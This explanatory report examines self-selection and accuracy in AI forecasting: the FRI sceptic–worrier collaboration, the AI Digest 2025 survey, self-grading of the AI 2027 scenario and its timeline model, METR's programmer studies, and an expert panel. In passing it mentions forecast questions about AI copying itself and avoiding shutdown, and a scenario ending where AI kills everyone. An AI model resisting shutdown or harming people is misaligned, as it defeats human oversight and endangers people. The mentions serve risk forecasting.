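One objection to the tournament was that participants had too many subjects to cover and never found the source of their disagreement about AI. The institute responded in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, reports the results.

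The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low estimates of AI risk in the tournament. The institute found the worried participants by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community to recommend people who could argue the case thoughtfully. The two groups read background material, wrote to each other on an online platform, and met on video calls over about eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant about 30.

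The tournament's participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024) explains in *Vox* that this meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", such as a population below one million for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The sceptics' change was not statistically significant, and in a group of 11 a couple of people can shift the median. Several participants attributed their lower estimates to events in AI rather than to the debate.

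The institute considered four possible explanations for the gap. The first was that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. Karger thought the discussions ruled this out, since by the end participants largely understood the opposing case. The second was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the institute asked both sides how likely some 40 events were to happen before 2030 and how much each would change their minds. The most useful single event would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

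An example shows why the figure is so small. One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the expected change in their estimate was about 0.02 percentage points.

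The calculation relies on the sceptics' forecasts of how AI will develop. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who as a group had underestimated AI progress in 2022. If they have also underestimated the chance of these events, they will change their minds more than they expect. The project did not test the combined effect of several such events, which might be much larger than the effect of one. The small figure shows that both sides expected to keep disagreeing, but this expectation may be wrong.

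The evidence was better for the other two explanations, different expectations about the long run and different views of how the world works. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the worried participants gave 88%. Their estimates were also fairly close, at 30% and 40%, for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included AI causing the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics believed that the world usually changes slowly and that people would have time to respond. They gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI and then hold back from using it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs, while the worried participants gave 4%. The worried participants reasoned from the arrival of humans, which quickly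 drove other species to extinction.

Each side also gave the most weight to the views of people like themselves. The worried participants would change their minds most if AI safety researchers changed theirs. The sceptics would do so if superforecasters raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI to at least 5%. Neither event ranked near the top for the other side. A group that relies on its own members' views has few ways to discover an error they all share, and this applied to both sides.

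### Did picking from the extremes guarantee the result?

The institute chose sceptics because their estimates were very low, and it relied on people concerned about AI to nominate the other side, so a large initial gap was certain. The worried side's first estimate in the collaboration was 25%, which was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%, whereas the typical AI expert's final estimate in the tournament was about 8 times the typical superforecaster's. Choosing people from the two ends therefore widened the gap roughly thirtyfold, ignoring the collaboration's slightly broader definition of catastrophe. The 25% and 0.1% estimates do not represent the views of AI experts and superforecasters in general.

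Selection probably did not cause the collaboration's participants to disagree, because the tournament found much the same disagreement without picking people for their views. Selection probably did make the participants somewhat more stubborn. The worried side lowered its estimate by a fifth, while the tournament's AI experts had halved theirs. But the tournament's superforecasters did not move towards the experts either, and many of them had estimates well above 0.1%.

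The sceptics' low estimates were settled opinions rather than a result of chance. Someone who entered a very low number in haste in 2022 would probably have given a higher one when asked again, and this alone would have brought the two sides closer. But the sceptics' median was still only 0.1% when the collaboration began, five months after ChatGPT came out, and it barely changed over the next eight weeks.

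The objection is weakest against the explanation of the gap. The institute selected the sceptics for their views on risk this century, not for their views on when powerful AI would arrive or what might happen over a thousand years, yet the two sides nearly agreed on those points. The tournament's question about AGI by 2070 gave similar evidence, since most of the gap remained when both groups assumed the same deadline. But the two sides could agree about 2100 and still differ by decades on when they expected powerful AI to arrive, and the contrast between a slow-changing and a fast-changing world may be sharper at the extremes than among people with moderate estimates. The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys a much wider range of people instead of asking them to debate.

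## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, but the organisers had not sought out people who expected AI to arrive soon. The AI Digest survey mostly reached people who did expect that. AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, created the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 11 questions about AI at the end of 2025. If enthusiasts expect too much of AI in the short run, their forecasts should have been too high.

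### Who answered

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted the survey through Twitter (now X), their mailing list and their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. The organisers had 421 respondents after filtering the data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less.

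Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The conference authors' date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047, but their milestone was harder, since AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, while about 40% of the conference authors gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

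### Forecasts and outcomes

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering (an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
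| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too high on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. It was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and clearly too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Small differences mean little here because the RE-Bench outcome comes from one model's results on five of the seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

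Because percentage scores stop at 100, they also limit how much a forecast can overshoot. Someone who expected AI to complete every Cybench task would have missed by 18 points, less than the median respondent did. FrontierMath and revenue are better tests of excessive optimism because both could have finished well below the forecasts. The median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and far too low for revenue.

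Outdated starting figures explain part of the two largest underestimates. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents forecast 62%, a rise of 27 points. If they had added the same rise to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Some also expected companies to withhold high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

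The revenue question had a similar problem, because its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. The question used a combined revenue of $4.7 billion for the companies, but Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion starting from $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Measured as a ratio, roughly half of the error came from the old figure and the rest from expecting too little growth.

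Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had forecast about $17 billion in revenue and overestimated almost every benchmark. She noted that this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's practical value.

The forecast for public concern was too high by a factor of three. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. But the error also resembles one from the tournament, where the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This forecast is the survey's clearest sign of self-selection bias, and it is about public opinion rather than the technology.

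### OpenAI's risk levels

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI's models would reach a higher risk level under the company's Preparedness Framework, which rated dangerous abilities from low to critical.

| Risk | Change in level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
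| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |

Respondents expected 1.55 increases across the three resolved questions, and all three happened. If the questions had been independent and the forecasts calibrated, there would have been about a 12% chance of this. The weapons result is disputable, however, because OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. The following month, Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to resolve the question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later recorded a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. Without that question, respondents expected 1.25 increases and two happened, which is unremarkable.

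Many respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help in making such weapons. Less enthusiastic groups also underestimated AI's abilities in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

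### The announcement of o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. People who had answered before the announcement gave a median forecast of about 10% for the end of 2025, roughly 30 points below the eventual outcome. AI passed that forecast before the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement gave a median of roughly 50%, about 10 points too high.

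The near-perfect median forecast of 40% came from combining these two errors. About two thirds of the people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement, and a different split would have produced a different median. Different people answered before and after, but the news is much more likely to have caused a 40-point jump than a sudden change in who was answering.

Some of the later overestimate may also come from the starting figure. OpenAI's 24% came from its own testing, but the survey used Epoch AI's results to decide the outcome, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

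In February 2025, the forecast for FrontierMath from 15 people in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was 65.7%, a larger overestimate than AI Digest's median. The Metaculus forecasts were higher than AI Digest's medians on all five benchmarks, which made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld and less accurate on the other three. Eight people forecast revenue of $16.3 billion, almost the same underestimate as in the AI Digest survey.

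### How often the intervals held the outcome

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%, whereas the Metaculus users in Dillon's audit had been far too confident. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so a single surprise could make many ranges wrong. The table is therefore based on seven outcomes, not hundreds of independent tests. Only between a third and two fifths of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

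### Early and late timelines in one community

Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The early group's average score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

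The groups had similar accuracy scores even though their forecasts differed. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. If the outcomes fell between the two groups' forecasts, one group could have been too high and the other too low by similar amounts, like the two invented forecasters of four AI milestones who had the same Brier score.

The result suggests that, within this community, when a person expects HLMI has little to do with how well they forecast benchmarks a year ahead. It can't show whether the community forecasts better or worse than outsiders. Even the group that expected HLMI later was hardly sceptical, since about four fifths of its members expected it between 2031 and 2040. Both groups had also seen the same starting figures and probably read many of the same people. A shared error would affect both groups' scores and might leave no difference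 between them. Only comparing the forecasts with outcomes can reveal such an error, and on the benchmarks this comparison shows no general tendency to expect too much progress.

Accurate benchmark forecasts also do not confirm the group's HLMI date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading of the results puts the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, but people who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away.

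Some people with very early timelines did well. Three members of the AI Futures Project who agreed to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained most, relative to others, on Cybench and public concern. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, was 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3, so when someone answered could affect their rank considerably.

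### How the organisers' outlook shaped the questions

Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking the outlook of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote, in which AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly. About half of the survey therefore covered benchmarks related to AI research, and much of the rest covered dangerous abilities. These are sensible questions for checking whether that scenario is coming true, but they favour respondents who already follow the subject. Respondents could extrapolate from recent benchmark scores, and AI companies were working hard to raise some of those scores.

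People who expect slow change often accept that benchmark scores will rise quickly, but doubt that this will affect the economy much. A high score on RE-Bench, for example, doesn't mean that AI can automate AI research, because the benchmark's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The survey had no questions on productivity, employment, robots or the share of firms that use AI every day, where people who expect slow change would have disagreed most with the enthusiasts. Its best measure of practical use was revenue, which even the enthusiasts underestimated.

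Lifland also made the final decisions on outcomes and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. Most outcomes were published numbers that left him little discretion, but the weapons question required more judgement.

### The 2026 survey so far

The second survey closed on 25 January 2026 and asks about the state of AI at the end of December. It adds questions on how much AI speeds up work and on whether Americans think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The outcomes are not yet known, but Cotra and traders on Manifold have forecast the same or similar measures, and their forecasts give an early indication of how accurate enthusiasts' forecasts will be.

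Software forecasts soon looked too low. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By March, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance that the time horizon would double in less than four months, compared with a long-run average of more than six.

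In August, Cotra checked ten other forecasts and estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, with several systems earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was roughly on track in video and still far from organising a wedding by itself. Cotra cautioned that she had chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

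A broader measure shows less sign of underestimation. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, which was 154 in January. Cotra forecast 169 for the end of the year, and the March odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the index at 161 in August. At the recent pace of 14 points a year reported by Epoch AI, it would end the year at about 166, so both forecasts will be too high unless progress sped up in the autumn.

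Forecasters may again overestimate public concern about AI. Cotra expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the top problem in December 2026, the same figure that respondents to the 2025 survey had wrongly predicted for December 2025. In August, the AI Futures Project said that the survey it uses to track public attention to AI still showed no increase, although AI seemed much more prominent to its members than it had a year before. As for approval, traders in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave about an 86% chance that the year's last YouGov poll would find more Americans seeing AI as mainly harmful than as mainly beneficial.

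## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' revisions

The AI Digest survey combined the forecasts of hundreds of people. Five people, including the survey's co-organiser, Eli Lifland, wrote a much better-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells a month-by-month story in which a leading AI company automates coding in early 2027, uses its AI to speed up research, and has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

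### The most likely year and the median year

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median dates when they published were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The most likely year usually comes before the median in forecasts like these, because AGI could arrive decades late but can't arrive before the forecast is made.

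Writing a scenario one step at a time can make the date earlier still. Suppose AI has to pass through three independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at each stage will get a total of three years, but the chance of going that fast is only 22%, and the median is five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, though they scrapped the first version and started again. Lifland described a related trade-off in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. Vague predictions are more likely to come true, but a detailed story can be useful even if it is improbable.

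Many readers took 2027 as the authors' central forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared the authors' old most likely year with a new median, and so made their revision look larger than it was.

### Grading the scenario

The authors grade themselves by pace. A score of 1 means that a measure is moving as fast as they predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, they expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly 0.4. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 such predictions, including these:

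| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Rise from 72% to 85% | 74.5% | About 0.2 (2.5 points of the 13 expected) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
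| Effect of AI on the speed of AI research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Lower than expected | 0.17 |

In February 2026, the authors estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. They averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave 58% or 66% depending on the kind of average. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight averaged only 53%. The authors' method gave them a lower score, but it was probably a better guide to AI's abilities.

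The blog Second Thoughts called the figure for research speed the most important part of the forecast and read the 17% as a sign that AI was having far less effect than predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had mainly changed their minds about the starting point. Suppose, for example, that they had believed AI was already speeding up research by 30% in April 2025 and predicted 60% by early 2026, but later decided that the true figures were 5% and 35%. The rise would be 30 points, as predicted, but measured from the original starting point it would be only five points, or 17% of the predicted rise. The authors could therefore have forecast the trend well while overestimating what AI could do when they published.

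By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and company valuations had roughly caught up by the spring. But the authors had also dropped some old predictions, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier one. The dropped predictions included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, among them the poor SWE-bench result, and computing predictions that had mostly done well.

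The authors' largest error was expecting public concern about AI to grow, because the survey they chose showed no sign of an increase. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament and the respondents to the AI Digest survey had made the same kind of mistake. Public concern is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, so the error is better evidence that the authors misjudged other people than that they misjudged the technology.

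AI 2027 also predicted that China's government would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. It was more accurate about everyday AI, correctly predicting that in 2025 agents for personal errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

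### Can forecasters grade themselves?

The authors chose the measures, the weights and the estimates of quantities that nobody can observe directly. They used the less flattering average and published the individual scores, which both count in their favour. The verbal predictions are easier to grade generously. One reader objected that the authors had never said how often a "frequently updated" model should change, and that they described the leading company's advantage without naming the company.

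An outsider's assessment was more favorable than the AI 2027 team's own. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September. Events had taken six months to cover five months of the scenario, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

The authors also have a cause to promote. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The proposal is more urgent if the scenario seems to be coming true, so they have a reason to grade the scenario generously. They may equally want to protect their reputation for honesty, and the 65% score suggests that they did not simply choose a grade to support their proposal.

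Early accuracy may also be weak evidence about the rest of the scenario. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, existing trends continue until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. People who reject the second story could have accepted much of the first. Lifland disagreed that there would be no useful evidence before early 2027, but thought the evidence would need careful interpretation. The grades so far cover only the first story, because 2027 has not begun.

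Attention creates a further selection effect. *AI 2027* cites its authors' earlier forecasting successes, and Kokotajlo was already known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario that many readers came to admire. He concedes that AI propaganda has been less effective than that scenario suggested. If 20 people each publish a scenario with a 10% chance of looking prescient, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Readers who discover that scenario afterwards will overestimate its author's skill. *AI 2027* is less open to this objection because it became famous before anyone could know whether it was accurate.

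A prominent failed forecast from the same community would be a useful comparison, and the best-documented one underestimated how fast AI would progress. After Todd published his case for AGI by 2030 in March 2025, many readers accused him of believing company hype. When he scored the article in October 2026, he found that the four sources of progress he had named were all still working, but that his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. He judged that leaders of AI companies were among the few who had been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

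### The criticism of the timelines model

The authors supported the scenario with a mathematical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes under that name examined the model's code. One of its two methods extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, starting from 15 minutes. The authors gave about a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

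4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the curve passes any threshold within that time, whatever the starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035. AI 2027 had treated the 10% as exact, and titotal found no good evidence for it.

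Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and agreed to drop one of the authors' arguments for the curve. He also released a new version of the model that allowed for uncertainty in the 10%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal was right to examine the gaps but sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data.

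The authors also admitted that a graph they had shared was wrong. It showed the length of tasks AI can complete growing faster than in a typical model run that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, so the table gives two scores for that measure. By early 2026, progress was 4% faster than in the typical run and 34% slower than on the graph.

Ten months after the start, the superexponential curve is only about 12% above an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling time. Ten months of data can hardly distinguish the two, so the higher score doesn't show that the superexponential curve is right. titotal's criticism matters for self-selection because it shows how much the model's dates depended on its authors' judgement, which their disposition can affect even when a computer calculates the result.

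The authors said in August 2026 that their newer model carried a similar risk, because they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing its inputs. They had tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the results of a simplified version. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods gave nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three.

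### How the authors' dates moved

The table shows the two men's median dates for AGI. The April 2026 figures come from applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
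| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Lifland's 2021 forecast was partly an attempt to correct for self-selection, based on a rule of thumb that people interested in AI and AI safety are "biased toward / selected for short timelines". Over the next four years he moved his forecast almost three decades earlier, closer to the views he had discounted, which suggests that he had overcorrected. He had good evidence for some of this change, such as unexpectedly fast progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. But he attributes part of a three-year shift in 2024 to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

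During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later by more than the time that had passed. Lifland was responding partly to corrections to the model and partly to a finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In early 2026 coding agents improved faster than either man had expected, and both men moved their dates earlier. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

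The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster, which meant that actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now forecast that AI would surpass the best human researchers in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all office work before 2028.

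If METR is right, the forecasters best known for expecting AI early had therefore been too cautious. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times faster. Other forecasters soon moved their dates too, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many of them as reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little independent support.

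Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that *AI 2027* projected AI could complete 80% of the time were more than 100 times as long as those it could complete in either company's real work, and at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. *AI 2027* based its curve on METR's test tasks, which are tidier than real research. Naam's comparison is therefore a weak test of the forecast for METR's tasks, but it seriously challenges the assumption that success on those tasks will carry over to research.

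### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR also found that AI slowed programmers down, and its follow-up experiment had self-selection in the opposite direction to the one people usually suspect. In the first experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second began that August with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

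METR (2026) reports that more programmers than before refused to take part in its study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

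Randomisation can't correct for tasks and people that never enter the experiment. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 40% on half of them and by nothing on the other half, so that the average saving is 20%. If programmers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 13%.

METR found that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. Even with assumptions chosen to favour AI, its author estimated a speed-up of only about 20%. But the adjustment relies on data from the programmers who took part, and some who refused may benefit more than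 any of them.

The revisions to *AI 2027* also use surveys of Anthropic's employees, which probably err in the other direction. The employees work for a company that sells AI, and they estimated their own speed-up, a method that METR's first experiment had shown to be unreliable. The September 2025 survey also covered only 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. The typical estimate rose from 1.25 times in that survey to four times in April 2026.

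Kokotajlo treated METR's lowest figure, 1.04 times, as roughly a lower bound and settled on a speed-up of two times. A simple version of the authors' model shows how much this choice matters. It assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder arrives when the total speed-up reaches 20 times:

months to wait = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

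| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR, low figure | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | METR, high figure | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic employees | Autumn 2027 |

Relying on the programmers who agreed to METR's conditions instead of Anthropic's employees would thus delay the forecast date by one and a half to two and a half years, with nothing else in the model changed. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, which might persuade more AI enthusiasts to take part, and fixed tasks, which would stop programmers from withholding the ones where AI helps most. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but it expects this would drive away even more of the people who value AI.

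## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The programmers who valued AI most refused METR's terms, and any survey can lose people in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried to limit this problem and measure what remains. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, it listed experts by stated criteria, invited them, and compared those who joined with those on the lists. Members answer five or six questions a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years.

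### Who joined

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute compiled a list for each of four kinds of expert.

| Group | How the institute found them | Names on the list | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two conferences | 719 | 61 (8.5%) |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on growth, technology or AI, a standing panel of prominent economists, and people at conferences on AI | 773 | 66 (8.5%) |
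| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models, and technical staff at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3.5%) |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 (10.9%) |

These 280 people were 7% of the names on the lists. That is about half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the institute was asking for a monthly commitment. It paid experts up to $2,000 a year and offered prizes for accuracy. Another 59 experts took part, presumably most through referrals. The institute had asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which helps guard against recruiting a circle of like-minded friends. By current job, the 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

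The institute invited 67 superforecasters and 60 took part, so refusals can't have distorted this group much. For the public sample, it invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a degree. Roughly 1,400 people took part, and the institute weighted their answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. People who enjoy long surveys may still differ from the public in ways this weighting doesn't correct for.

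Some members had left by the second survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts (82% of the group), 58 superforecasters (97%) and 1,022 members of the public (73%) answered it. Losses then slowed, and only 4% fewer experts answered the third survey than the second.

Experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, so they were more than twice as likely to join as everyone else. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, so they were less than half as likely to join. Both differences are larger than the 1.5-fold gaps between demographic groups in AI Impacts' survey. But the institute defined ties to effective altruism broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money from the movement.

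The institute corrected for these differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives each respondent a weight, then adjusts the weights to match the target for one characteristic at a time, repeating the cycle until all the characteristics are close to their targets. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism accounted for 12% of the total expert weight and lab staff for 16%, and the main results barely changed.

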